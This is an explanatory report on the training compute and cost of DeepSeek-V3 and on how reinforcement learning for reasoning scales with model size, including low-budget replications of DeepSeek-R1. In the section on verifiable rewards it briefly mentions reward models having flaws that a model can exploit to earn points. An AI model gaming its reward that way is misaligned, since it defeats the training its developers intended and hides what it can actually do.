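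The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export controls. It does AI training calculations about as fast, but the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. V3's chips nevertheless worked about as fast as Llama's. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists 380 to 430 trillion operations per second for each of Meta's chips, and DeepSeek's figure is 385 or 432 trillion, depending on how one counts attention. DeepSeek therefore used fewer chip-hours because its model needed fewer operations, not because each chip did more work.

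### Fewer operations per token

The mixture of experts is the only one of DeepSeek's main techniques that greatly reduces training compute. All but the first three of V3's 61 layers contain 256 small experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores, and their outputs are added together, weighted by score. Each token therefore passes through nine of the 257 experts in a layer, or about 3.5%.

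A router may send too many tokens to a few experts. Because the experts sit on different chips, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that it adds to the expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount.

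DeepSeek tested this method on models with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters. Their error in predicting text from the Pile, measured in bits per byte, fell from 0.727 to 0.724 in the smaller model and from 0.656 to 0.652 in the larger. These gains are small and about equal, and the larger runs took only about four times as much compute as the smaller ones, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of scale. In other experiments, a penalty applied to a whole batch of text worked as well as the biases. The improvement therefore seems to come from letting individual passages use the experts unevenly, which allows the experts to specialize.

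The advantage of MoE itself probably grows with scale. If the trend Tian and colleagues measured continued to V3's level of compute, the gain would be about 12x, enough to account for the whole difference from Llama. This can't be confirmed from V3, because DeepSeek did not train a dense model of similar quality for comparison. Sanderson and colleagues mention an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters that matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5x. The increase from 2.5x to 11x looks like scale dependence, but both numbers compare models that different companies trained on different data.

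### Less memory and faster training

When a Transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. In long conversations, this store takes up much of the chips' memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short list, from which the model can reconstruct what it needs. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas ordinary attention of the same size would store 32,768.

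At two bytes per number, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token across all the layers. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, even though it saves memory by sharing keys and values between parts of the attention mechanism. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes with V3 and 66 with Llama. The technique mainly makes the model cheaper to use and has little effect on training compute. Its benefit grows with the length and number of conversations, but these comparisons can't show whether it also depends on training compute.

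DeepSeek also did most of the calculations in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and in theory doubles the speed of the calculations. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so when one value is unusually large, the small ones can round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scales the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, so after every 128 of them DeepSeek moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip. Sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stay at higher precision.

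In tests on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, 8-bit training kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. It saves time and memory but no operations, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP would include none of its benefit. There is no sign that the benefit grows with scale. If anything, large models need more care, because rounding errors get worse as the sums get longer. The speedup was probably well below the theoretical factor of two. V3's chips ran at about 44% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, or 22% of their top speed for 8-bit ones.

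Multi-token prediction adds a small module that learns to predict the token after next, which slightly increases the computation needed for training. DeepSeek tested it on models of two sizes, and the effect varied by measure. Error on the Pile hardly changed, staying at 0.729 in the smaller model and falling from 0.658 to 0.657 in the larger. But scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 20.7 to 26.8 in the smaller model and from 44.5 to 53.7 in the larger. On MMLU, the smaller model gained three points and the larger lost one. These results don't establish whether the benefit depends on scale.

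The module also speeds up the finished model by predicting an extra token at each step, which the main model then checks. According to Zhao and colleagues, these predictions are right 80% to 90% of the time, and V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast as it would without the module.

The last technique deals with the H800's weak connections. The experts in each layer of V3 are spread over eight machines with eight chips each, and sending tokens between them takes about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for every transfer would be idle about half the time. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, has each chip work on two batches of text at once, calculating for one while the other's data is in transit. The router also chooses each token's experts from at most four of the eight machines. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, then reaches the right chips through the faster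 links inside it.

These measures hide most of the delay, but DeepSeek has to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and the chips are still idle for about 10% of each training step. The technique saves up to half the training time but does not reduce the number of operations. Its benefit depends on the size of the cluster, because a developer with one machine has no traffic between machines to hide.

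### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's widely quoted cost figure is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At the same price per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure for V3 excludes earlier research and all test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. In post-training, V3 learned from examples that DeepSeek had generated with an internal version of its reasoning model R1, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training can hardly include developing that model.

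The tests of load balancing, 8-bit training and multi-token prediction took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP if DeepSeek ran each comparison separately. That is nearly a fifth of the compute used for the final run, or about $1 million at the same rental price. This estimate doesn't include failed experiments or the work on earlier models that produced the mixture-of-experts design and the compressed attention.

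Owning the chips costs much more than renting them for two months. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and weaker H20s, and estimates that they cost about $1 billion. At that average price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $41 million. Connecting them would cost another $9 million, based on Zhao and colleagues' estimates of network costs.

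Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors. He writes that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so people who contrasted V3's $6 million with the billions American companies spend were comparing one training run with whole company budgets.

### Was Llama a fair comparison?

The 11-fold difference in compute measures DeepSeek's efficiency only if Llama was a good example of what others could do at the time. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. Its scaling experiments suggested that 405 billion parameters was about the right size for a dense model given its data and compute budget, but a different design or better data might have achieved the same results with less compute.

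The models' training data differed. About a quarter of Llama's training text was mathematics and reasoning, and another 17% was computer code. DeepSeek doesn't give V3's proportions but says it raised the share of mathematics and programming compared with its previous model. A comparison with a third model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, helps show how much the data mix could matter. The scores below are for the models before post-training, and DeepSeek tested all three the same way.

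| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | MoE | Dense | Dense |
| Training operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 394 billion |
| Error on the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
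| MATH (competition mathematics) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |

Qwen2.5 beat Llama on MMLU and MATH with about a sixth of the operations per token. Qwen2.5 is dense and doesn't use DeepSeek's techniques, so a developer could evidently outscore Llama on such tests by other means, most likely better-targeted data. V3's wins in mathematics are therefore weak evidence for the value of its design. Qwen2.5 used only 1.6 times as many operations per token as V3, although V3 scored higher.

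But Qwen2.5 did much worse than Llama at predicting the varied text of the Pile and at recalling facts, while V3 nearly matched Llama on the Pile and equaled it on factual recall. These results are better evidence that DeepSeek achieved broadly similar quality with about a tenth of the compute. They still don't show how much of the saving came from the mixture of experts and how much from better data. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that such factors confound the 11x figure. They consider another comparison more reliable, in which the Switch Transformer, an earlier MoE model, trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same compute per token.

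### A break with the trend?

Llama was probably already inefficient for its time. If it had represented the best methods of July 2024, an 11.5-fold saving by December would mean that the compute needed was falling about 350-fold a year. The fastest published estimate is about 60-fold a year.

Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 4x a year, so a model as good as those two should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. He also judges V3 to be somewhat weaker than they are, equivalent to a twofold difference in training cost. A model of V3's quality that followed the trend should then have cost about eight times less than the American models, and he concludes that V3 was at best on trend.

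The argument depends on two guesses and an undisclosed training cost. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $40 million, V3 cost 3.6 to 7.2 times less to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly short of the expected factor of eight. Ho and colleagues' slower rate of 2.83x a year would lower the expected factor to 5.7, near the middle of that range. If V3 was as good as the American models, the same slower rate would put it up to 2.5 times ahead of the trend, and none of these assumptions makes it a tenfold leap.

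Benchmark results after post-training somewhat support his view of V3's quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (65.0 against 59.1), and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software (50.8 against 42.0). V3 scored higher on MATH-500 (90.2 against 78.3), where the examples from R1 probably helped.

Others saw V3 as evidence that a shortage of chips had made Chinese developers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress as engineers learn to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei, who defends the controls, replies that they were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

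Each side seems partly right, judging by V3's techniques. DeepSeek designed its communication methods around the H800's slow links between chips, so the controls did influence its engineering. But those methods mostly made up for the slower links. The large saving in operations came from the mixture of experts, which American researchers had developed years before the controls. V3 was mostly a skillful combination of methods that other developers could use too. Barnett lists 17 pretraining innovations in V3, of which only five came from DeepSeek, and he suspects that even this overstates DeepSeek's share because developers tend to cite their own work.

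Even an on-trend result matters for catch-up. According to Amodei, DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and it was the first company to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, a first for a Chinese company. This shows that DeepSeek could keep pace with efficiency improvements, but not that it was more efficient than the American leaders of the time, whose methods and costs are mostly secret.

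### How constrained was DeepSeek?

DeepSeek had fewer chips than the leading companies. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but it installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". But if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in total, as reported, the V3 cluster held only about 4% of them. Amodei guessed that this total was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, though he expected the gap to grow.

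A small laboratory would need years to train V3. Training took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. It would take more than three years on 100 of the same chips, and about 40 years on eight, if the model fit in their memory. At 8 bits each, the parameters alone fill 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs considerably more.

A university group would also lack the compute to develop the methods. DeepSeek tested each new technique on small models and then on larger ones before the final run, and the larger test runs took about 7 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP each. The group could still copy the published techniques at whatever scale its compute allows.

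V3 therefore shows that a moderately constrained developer, one with thousands of chips, strong engineers and enough spare compute for large experiments, can train a nearly leading model with a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. Very small developers benefited mainly because DeepSeek let anyone download the model. According to Zhao and colleagues, a server that costs about $10,000 can run the full model at nearly 20 tokens a second.

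## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning need a large model?

DeepSeek followed V3 with the reasoning model R1, which it trained mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. This can improve a model with fewer than a billion parameters, but larger and better-pretrained models usually gain more. Nobody has yet measured how RLVR's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

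### Learning from a group of attempts

A verifiable reward is a score that a program calculates, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, contrasts it with a learned reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The program takes almost no compute to run, always gives the same answer the same score, and has fewer flaws that a model can exploit to earn points. But no simple program can judge whether an essay is good or advice is helpful.

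DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, often 16, and the training software gives each correct attempt a score of 1 and each wrong one a 0. The software then subtracts the group's average from each score and adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

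If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the values to about +1.7 and −0.6. With this division, a single correct attempt among 16 counts about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

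### When successes are too rare

This makes RLVR inefficient for a weak model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Average number of attempts for each group with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |
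| 0.01% | 0.16% | About 10,000 |

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 35 times as many attempts as one that succeeds 5% of the time before it has something to learn from. If the weaker model has a tenth of the parameters, each attempt takes roughly a tenth of the compute, but the weaker model still uses about 3.5 times as much compute in total.

Developers can avoid much of this waste by choosing easier problems, showing the model worked solutions first or giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model of only 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Training on one machine with four chips raised the model's average share of exactly correct answers from 9% to between 27% and 31% on seven benchmarks, including six that it had not trained on. Of the three reward schemes tested,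 the all-or-nothing reward did worst in every comparison, even though the benchmarks also scored exact correctness. The researchers suspect that partial credit helps because it creates more differences within each group, but they didn't establish this.

A small model can learn by RLVR if it succeeds often enough at the start. How large the model must be depends on how hard the problems are.

### Curves with a ceiling

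*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of how RLVR scales, and used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s. It mostly trained one model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, the study measured the model's average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems.

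The success rate rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. The researchers described it with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

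Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | CISPO somewhat faster |
| Reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
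| More problems per training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating attempts continuously instead of in batches | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the rewards | About the same | Little difference |

The distinction is less clear than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. Returning to the older loss function, for example, mostly reduced B, from 2.01 to 1.77. Apparently a good recipe can compensate for one poor choice. The ceiling also varied by about 0.02 between runs of the same recipe.

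A change that raises the ceiling is a scale-dependent gain. Suppose two recipes have ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61, and both start at 0.30 with the same C_mid and a B of 2. The recipe with the lower ceiling needs 1.5 times as much compute as the other to reach a success rate of 0.45, 2.3 times as much to reach 0.50 and 4.4 times as much to reach 0.515. The gain grows without limit as the target approaches 0.52, and the recipe with the lower ceiling cannot reach 0.53 with any amount of compute.

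Short tests can mislead for the same reason. Longer reasoning and larger batches both looked worse early in training but gave better results later. The researchers address this by fitting the curve and comparing ceilings, but they had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours of each run to get stable fits. Each comparison in their first round ran for 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, which would take about three weeks on eight of the same chips. This is feasible for a startup but slow for a university group with many ideas to test.

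Khatri and colleagues also applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. But the two models differ in design as well as size, and the comparison excludes the compute Meta spent on pretraining them.

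### Changing the base model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with the same version of GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They then measured the failure rate L on 500 other problems and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log C + constant, with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

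Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, N is the number of parameters and k is the rate at which failures fall as compute grows. A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, K_max, and one with 9N₀ parameters learns at 90% of K_max. Larger models therefore learn more from each operation, despite needing more operations per attempt, but this advantage levels off. In the experiments, the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model performed better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because it completed more training steps with the same compute. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

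These results don't separate size from the quality of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, separated them by training models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch to play chess, which takes little enough compute to test many combinations of size and pretraining. They trained each model first on records of human games, then on artificial examples of reasoning about moves. They then trained some of the models on puzzles with RLVR, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

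Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. The rank correlation was −0.93 when the models had used 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more games also gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Model size affected this gain less than the amount of pretraining text did. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They started reinforcement learning in mathematics from 14 versions of the model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the later versions improved faster and reached higher scores.

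RLVR thus seems to need a well-pretrained model more than a large one. This helps developers with few chips, since they can download an open-weight model that someone else has pretrained. Those who have to pretrain their own will end up with a weaker model, and reinforcement learning will then improve it less.

Larger models also benefited more in two other experiments from 2026, although neither used an answer key. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the reward came from comparing pairs of answers to open-ended tasks. The trained model beat its starting version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion (50% would mean no improvement). In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), models helped check their own answers during training. First-attempt accuracy improved at every size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, but the chance of success within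 several attempts improved consistently only in the two largest models. Larger models are also better at judging answers, which may partly explain both results. This advantage would matter less when a program checks the answers.

### New abilities or better odds?

The importance of the base model fits Yue and colleagues' 2025 argument that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. As evidence, they compared models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by RLVR did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when k was large.

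A made-up example shows how this can happen. A base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 99% and lowers the second to zero, because the model learns to use the strategy that works on the first problem and stops using the one that works on the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from about 30% to about 50%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

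Liu and colleagues came to a different conclusion the same year. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 chip-hours and reported that it found solutions the base model couldn't and rivaled larger models on some benchmarks. A small model can evidently gain a great deal if training is long and stable enough.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can either lower or raise coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in repeated attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared results over up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, training usually raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage over 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen rarely solved at first, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to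 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%.

The researchers also used a language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

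In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts barely improved, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more.

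RLVR can evidently make rare solutions common. This is valuable even if it never creates new ones, because a user who can't check the answers can't pick the one correct attempt out of 1,024. But a model has to find a success before reinforcement learning can reinforce it, so reinforcement learning is an unreliable substitute for the abilities a model acquires in pretraining.

### A tenfold gain, measured at one scale

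Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would need about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains between 1x and 100x, with 10x as a central value, though the relationship between those two models is also a guess.

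Epoch AI attributes about half of this gain to training and half to longer thinking during use, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The two effects multiply, so each would be about 3x. The longer thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The gain also varies by task. It was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond for one version of Claude, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

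The estimate doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale. Testing that would require pairs of models, with and without reasoning training, at several levels of compute. Epoch AI had suitable pairs only from two leading companies and too few data points to fit curves for Qwen or DeepSeek models. A developer with a hundredth of the compute therefore shouldn't assume that reasoning training will give it a 10x gain.

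Forethought considers it likely that RLVR's benefits depend strongly on scale, but describes the evidence as suggestive. It notes that RLVR needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and cites reports that small models level off far below larger ones and learn a less varied set of behaviors. The chess results add some support. For the model with 20 million parameters, the optimal share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, so reinforcement learning became more valuable relative to further pretraining. This was probably partly because such a small model had little left to gain from pretraining. When Shen and colleagues used their fitted formula to optimize model size as well, the share rose only from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

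A clean measurement would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after data selection, pretraining and often further specialized training, and a difference in any of these can change the result. Forethought adds that RLVR is probably most valuable for helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which no agreed public measure exists. Success on problems like those in training is easier to measure but less important.

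The choice of score can hide a scaling trend. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and found that average reward was hard to extrapolate, because points don't rise evenly with learning. When they instead ranked the agents by which scored higher on the same levels, they found a regular trend over a hundredfold range of compute. In one of the games, however, the best model size did not grow steadily with the compute budget, and the researchers doubt that every reinforcement-learning task has a scaling law. Their agents were not language models, but the same doubt applies to a mixture of very different reasoning tasks.

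### Reinforcement learning's growing share

When reasoning models first appeared, reinforcement learning was a small part of their training. DeepSeek spent about 100,000 H800-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned without example solutions. According to Khatri and colleagues, this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute overall than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model.

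The table shows how such growth would affect a developer with the cluster that trained V3, assuming the same price of $2 per chip-hour. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Amount of reinforcement learning | Share of V3's pretraining compute | Time on 2,048 H800s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 3.75% | 2 days | $0.2 million |
| Ten times as much | 37.5% | 20 days | $2 million |
| A hundred times as much | 375% | 203 days | $20 million |

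R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took so little compute that a shortage of chips hardly restricted it. Nearly all the compute went into the base model, which DeepSeek already had. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o with relatively little post-training. If so, the tenfold difference comes mostly from pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a developer with a tenth of the chips has to do less reinforcement learning or spend far longer on it.

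A compute-constrained developer can reuse training problems. Tan and colleagues found that using each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using fresh problems, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. The developer can also concentrate on one subject, but what a model learns there may not carry over to others. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics improved programming but did not help in every other subject. Training on a stronger model's answers can supply some of the missing skills, but Epoch AI expects that models will still need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. A compute-constrained developer is therefore likely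 to match a leader in mathematics well before it matches the leader across all subjects.

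## What did the low-budget replications of DeepSeek-R1 reproduce?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within weeks small teams announced that they had reproduced it for between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars. They had reproduced only the last and cheapest part of its training, which teaches an existing model to reason at length, and they tested it mostly on mathematics. None of them pretrained a model. The largest model they started from had taken about as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba had released it for free.

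Press accounts often treated different projects as the same achievement. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, for example, describes a project that taught a small model to play one number game. Other teams started with a model that had already learned from R1, or trained a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The costs of these projects are hard to compare because their starting points were so different.

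### Reinforcement learning on a base model

The $30 project was Pan, Zhang and colleagues' *TinyZero* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley. It used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46, as 25 + 3 × 7. A program can check any answer instantly, so the game suits RLVR. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed and stopped, but one with 1.5 billion learned to search, and one with 3 billion learned to try a combination, check the result and try again. This shows that a small model can learn to check its own work, but it doesn't show that the model can then solve other kinds of problem.

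*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to DeepSeek's own experiment. The team, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. DeepSeek had scored 47.0% with reinforcement learning on the same base model.

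Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but they probably used more compute, unless their answers were much shorter. Each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for DeepSeek, so their 1,200 steps took about 9.8 million answers, while DeepSeek's 10,000 or so took a little over 5 million. They also trained a second network of the same size to estimate how well each answer was going, which DeepSeek's method avoids.

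*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied one simple recipe to ten base models, using only about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. The table combines its results for Qwen2.5 with those of Hu and colleagues. All scores are averages over repeated attempts at AIME 2024.

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | After SimpleRL-Zoo | After Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
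| 0.5 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion | 0.3% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| 14 billion | 3.4% | 14.2% | Not tested |
| 32 billion | 4.5% | 27.2% | 48.1% |

The two projects got similar results up to 7 billion parameters, even though one used many more problems. At 32 billion, the project with more problems scored far higher. This fits the idea that larger models benefit more from additional reinforcement learning, but the training methods also differed in other ways. For instance, Open-Reasoner-Zero gave only its 32-billion-parameter model a final stage of training on 13,000 especially hard problems.

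The smallest model size that works depends on the test and on who pretrained the model. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, Zeng and colleagues raised even the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 15.8% to 34.4%. On AIME, their recipe left Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-Math 7B below 1%, while Qwen2.5 7B reached 15.6%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that early attempts with a dense model of 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 16 billion brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive. Reinforcement learning began to work well at 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek recommends large models for this kind of research. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 training steps. Evidently, a small model can learn this way if its pretraining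 prepared it well enough.

### Starting from a stronger model's answers

Reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model produced AIME scores of about 4%. Two other projects scored far higher at that size, but both trained their models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

*DeepScaleR* (Luo, Tan et al., 2025) started with a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Further reinforcement learning, costing about $4,500, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 43.1%, so the starting model already had two thirds of the final score. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese social-media company Weibo released in November 2025, scored 80.3% on the same test after about $7,800 of additional training, slightly above R1's 79.8%. But it knew much less science, scoring 46.7% on GPQA Diamond compared with R1's 71.5%.

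Some teams didn't use reinforcement learning at all. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues reported 57.1% with 817 examples and a model of the same size. Training on so few examples probably helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, by working at length and checking its steps, rather than teaching it much new mathematics.

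The low-budget training recipe has since worked outside mathematics. One example is a small search agent from 2026, although it still got more than two thirds of its answers wrong.

Guo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with distillation directly. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples generated mainly with DeepSeek's reasoning models.

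| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's data | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation gave better results on every test and probably took less compute, since the model only had to train on finished solutions instead of generating millions of its own. But this comparison leaves out the compute that went into R1, and Guo and colleagues expect that going beyond existing models will still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

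### The cost of the model underneath

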